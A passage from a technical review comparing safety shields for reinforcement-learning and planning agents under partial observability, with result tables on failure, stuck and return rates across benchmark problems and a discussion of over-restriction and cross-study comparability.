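Scarbro and Mangal trained one controller per problem by reinforcement learning, without a shield. When the shield blocks the controller's choice, a random allowed action replaces it. The controller's reward depends only on surviving, so the experiments don't show whether it would have completed a task such as crossing the grid.

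They ran each condition 200 times. For every shield with a threshold, they tried nine values of β from 0.50 to 0.95 and reported two of them. The lowest-failure setting is the value with the fewest failures, with ties broken by the stuck rate, and the highest-safe setting is the value with the most safe runs.

The experiments also used two kinds of sensor. Each "uniform" run drew the sensor's error rates at random from their confidence intervals. The "adversarial" runs used one set of error rates, which a search picked to cause many failures. The search targeted the interval shield wherever that shield could run, so the chosen rates aren't necessarily the worst for the other shields.

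The table gives results for the lowest-failure settings in the uniform runs. Each cell shows the failure rate followed by the stuck rate, in percent. The remaining runs were safe.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
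| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |

The support shield had some of the lowest failure rates on TaxiNet and Obstacle, but it produced no safe runs there because every run either got stuck or failed. The adversarial runs were similar, with 96.5% stuck on TaxiNet and 98% on Obstacle. On CartPole, the support shield did about as well as the others.

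The 9% failure rate on TaxiNet is puzzling. With no winning support, the shield should block every action at the first step, so no run could fail. Scarbro and Mangal don't explain these failures. On CartPole, the support shield probably fails because it relies on estimated error rates, which may put the chance of a rare error at zero even though that error can occur in the test runs.

The highest-safe settings give a different ranking. The table omits CartPole, where the same settings won under both rules.

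| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | too large |
| Memoryless | 64 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 | 3 / 0 |
| Single-belief | 36 / 1 | 30 / 28 | 0.5 / 37.5 |
| Sampling | 39 / 1 | 21.5 / 46 | 0.5 / 81 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 20.5 / 48.5 | too slow |

The single-belief shield now has the highest share of safe runs on TaxiNet (63%) and Obstacle (42%), and the memoryless shield has the highest share on Refuel (97%).

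### How many of the blocks were unnecessary?

Comparing the two settings gives a rough estimate of over-restriction. Lowering β frees some runs that would have got stuck. If most of the freed runs end safely, the stricter setting was restricting the agent a lot for little gain in safety. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the single-belief shield in the uniform runs.

| Problem | Change in β | Fewer stuck | More failed | More safe |
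|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.95 to 0.90 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Obstacle | 0.95 to 0.90 | 24.5 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Refuel | 0.90 to 0.50 | 46.5 | 0.5 | 46 |

On TaxiNet and Refuel, almost all the additional runs that got stuck at the stricter setting would have succeeded at the looser one. On Obstacle, more than half of the runs freed by the looser setting failed, so the stricter setting was preventing accidents. The same shield, with the same thresholds, can be far too strict in one problem and about right in another.

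The estimate is rough because it is based on net changes, which don't show how individual runs changed from one setting to the other. Part of each gain may also be luck, because Scarbro and Mangal picked the best of nine settings from the same runs they report.

Luck also affects the comparison between the interval shield and the single-belief shield. On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of uniform runs at β = 0.90 but in 34% at the stricter β = 0.95. The lowest-failure rule keeps only the 25.5% figure. The next table compares the two shields at equal thresholds, with failure and stuck rates in percent.

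| TaxiNet runs | β | Single-belief | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.90 | 36 / 1 | 25.5 / 21.5 |
| Uniform | 0.95 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 34 / 26.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.90 | 38.5 / 1.5 | 33.5 / 20 |
| Adversarial | 0.95 | 37.5 / 14 | 27 / 34.5 |

The interval shield failed less often in every row, by 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. On average across the four rows, for every 100 runs, it prevented about 7 failures but left about 18 more runs stuck. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad it is for an aircraft to get stuck.

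In a separate set of adversarial TaxiNet runs, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the confidence intervals, and the gap was smaller. At its best setting, the interval shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%.

Some of the interval shield's extra caution comes from its simplified set of beliefs. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal found that its worst-case scores were on average about 0.05 lower than the lowest scores among sampled beliefs. At β = 0.95, a difference of that size is enough to block an action whose real worst-case score is 0.99. Sampling can miss the real worst case, so the true difference may be smaller.

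No shield brought the TaxiNet failure rate below 25% without stopping most runs. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the sensor is the main limit, since a shield can't recover information that the camera never supplied.

### Why keeping track of history did not help in Refuel

The single-belief shield avoided all failures in Refuel at β = 0.90 but got stuck in 84% of runs. Even at β = 0.50, the lowest threshold in the tests, it got stuck in 37.5% of runs. In those runs, the rover reached a point where every action had less than a 50% chance of being allowed by the true-state shield.

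Scarbro and Mangal attribute this paralysis to their removal of the crash and fuel signals. Without these signals, even an accurate belief can be spread over states that require different actions. The threshold rule probably makes this worse because it can let the rover drive into the same kind of trap as the robot that advances to the dark doors.

Most of the stuck rovers were probably not in serious danger. Under the memoryless shield at β = 0.50, no run got stuck and only 3% failed.

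### How far the observations pin down the state

Scarbro and Mangal attribute the differences between the problems to how much an observation narrows down the state. In CartPole, a single observation almost identifies the state, so every shield they could run works well. In Obstacle, each observation fits many cells that require different moves. The number of observations is a poor guide by itself, since TaxiNet has as many observations as states, but its camera makes so many errors that one observation still leaves several possible states.

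The explanation fits all four problems, but the experiments don't test it in isolation, because the problems also differ in size, dynamics and number of actions. CartPole has only two actions, which Scarbro and Mangal give as another reason why its shields don't get stuck. They report no results for an unshielded controller, so the high safe rate on CartPole may be due more to the controller than to any shield.

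They also compared their shields with the conformal shield of Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, which guards against a whole set of states for each camera image. This comparison used the TaxiNet dynamics with a different, simulated camera, so its figures don't match the earlier ones. The table gives results for the uniform runs at the lowest-failure settings and has a second row for the conformal shield at a lower confidence level.

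| Shield | Fails | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Single-belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Sampling | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |

At high confidence, the conformal shield avoids failures by stopping almost every run. At lower confidence, it stops no runs, but three quarters of them fail. There is little middle ground because the shield uses neither the history nor the probabilities of the states within each set. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the error margins for the three belief-based shields are consistent with 100 runs rather than the stated 200.

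### Planners that work with a shield

A shielded agent can earn little reward because the shield blocks too much or because the agent plans badly around it. The difference is visible in experiments by Sheng and colleagues, who combined support shields with POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the best average return. One version removes blocked actions from the immediate choice but ignores the shield in the simulated futures. The other applies the shield to both.

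The table shows the average return over ten runs with a single shield for the whole problem. The last column gives the average number of times the unshielded agent was in an unsafe state. Neither shielded version was ever in an unsafe state.

| Problem | No shield | Shield on next action only | Shield in simulations too | Unsafe states without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 37 states | 978.9 | 929.9 | 968.1 | 1.0 |
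| Obstacle, 65 states | 972.0 | 977.1 | 980.1 | 2.0 |
| Obstacle, 82 states | 974.0 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 1.9 |
| Refuel, 272 states | 861.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 20.4 |
| Refuel, 470 states | 741.9 | −261.6 | 904.5 | 40.0 |
| Rocks, 4,157 states | 1,001.1 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 0.7 |

In the larger Refuel problem, the same shield produced returns of −261.6 and 904.5, so its strictness alone can't explain the low figure. The low return fits Zhitnikov and Indelman's warning about plans that rely on actions a shield will block. When the planner took the shield into account, the zero-risk requirement reduced the return by at most about 1% in Obstacle, and the shielded planner got a higher return than the unshielded one in the other problems.

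Larger problems required Sheng and colleagues' factored shield, which divides the problem into parts. In the largest Refuel problem, with 1,081 states, it raised the return from −199.0 to 933.6. In the largest Rocks problem, with 1.2 million states, the return fell from 1,008.0 to 540.4. The full shield was too large to compute there, so we can't tell how much of this loss comes from the division.

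Carr and colleagues' compositional shields extend the support shield to problems about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. Dividing the problem lowered the success rate during training but not afterward.

### Running out of battery

In some problems, the only danger is running out of a resource. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, study agents that must reach a goal without ever emptying their battery. The agent knows its battery level and can tell when it is at a charging station, but the rest of the state may be hidden. For each support B and action a, their method computes the lowest battery level τ(B, a) at which the action is still acceptable. The shield allows a exactly when

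current level ≥ τ(B, a).

An action is acceptable if, whatever happens next, some policy can still reach the goal with probability one and never run out of resources. The shield is exact, meaning it blocks no policy that meets the specification, so any remaining restriction comes from requiring zero risk.

Ajdarów and colleagues tested the shield with POMCP on three tasks: a version of the tiger problem in which listening uses energy, an underwater vehicle that drifts with the current, and an electric car in Manhattan with unknown traffic. Each cell shows the percentage of runs in which the agent kept some charge and the percentage in which it reached the goal.

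| Problem | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, listening 85% accurate | 99.9 / 99.4 | 100 / 99.5 |
| Tiger, listening 60% accurate | 86.8 / 48.5 | 100 / 57.3 |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 61 / 60 | 100 / 98 |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 6 / 5 | 100 / 87 |
| Car in Manhattan | 99 / 56 | 100 / 50 |

The underwater vehicle did much better with the shield, but the comparison overstates the shield's benefit. The unshielded planner ignores the battery level, even though an empty battery ends the run before the vehicle reaches the goal.

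Only the car reached its goal less often with the shield, in 50% of runs compared with 56% without it. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that a quick route carries a small risk of emptying the battery, so the shield forces the car to take a slower one. A user who accepts a small risk would want to avoid this kind of over-restriction. But with 100 runs each, the difference could easily be chance.

### What can be compared across the studies

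Researchers often test shields on problems with the same name but different rules. Obstacle is the clearest case.

| Study | States | Observations | Result with the support shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carr and colleagues | 37 | 3 | A random agent reaches the exit in about 47 steps |
| Sheng and colleagues | 37 | 20 | Return of 968, against 979 without a shield |
| Scarbro and Mangal | 50 | 3, with added noise | Stuck in 98–99% of runs |

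The support shield works in the original maze even though the agent observes only whether it has reached a trap, the exit or neither. Having few possible observations therefore can't be the whole reason the agent gets stuck in Scarbro and Mangal's version. The noise they added is a more likely cause, because it can keep observations from ruling out states. This remains an inference because their maze also differs in size.

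They also changed Refuel, because a trained agent could already solve the original almost perfectly, which left little for a shield to improve. The stuck rates from their version are therefore weak evidence of how restrictive a shield would be in the original, where Carr et al. and Sheng et al. used support shields successfully.

Returns aren't comparable across studies either. The penalty for hitting a trap in Obstacle is 1,000 points in Carr and colleagues' experiments and 5 in Sheng and colleagues'. Comparisons within one study are safer, such as those between two shields on the same problem or the same planner with and without a shield. The absence of violations also holds across studies, provided the model includes everything that can happen.

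None of these studies added or removed a sensing action while holding everything else fixed. The closest is the tiger problem of Ajdarów and colleagues, in which only the accuracy of listening changes. When accuracy dropped from 85% to 60%, the share of shielded runs that ended with an open door fell from 99.5% to 57.3%, because the agent needed to listen much longer before it was worth opening a door. The shield did not cause this drop, since its decisions depend only on which observations are possible, and those are the same at both accuracies.

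When Carr and colleagues let agents see the true state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six problems, even without a shield. That shows how much of the difficulty comes from the hidden state, but not how much a single sensing action would help. Vahs and colleagues kept the safety filter fixed and added a controller that gathers information, but the robot had the same sensors and movements with and without it. Evade would be a good setting for the missing experiment, because a researcher could remove the scan, recompute the shield and count how many more moves it blocks.
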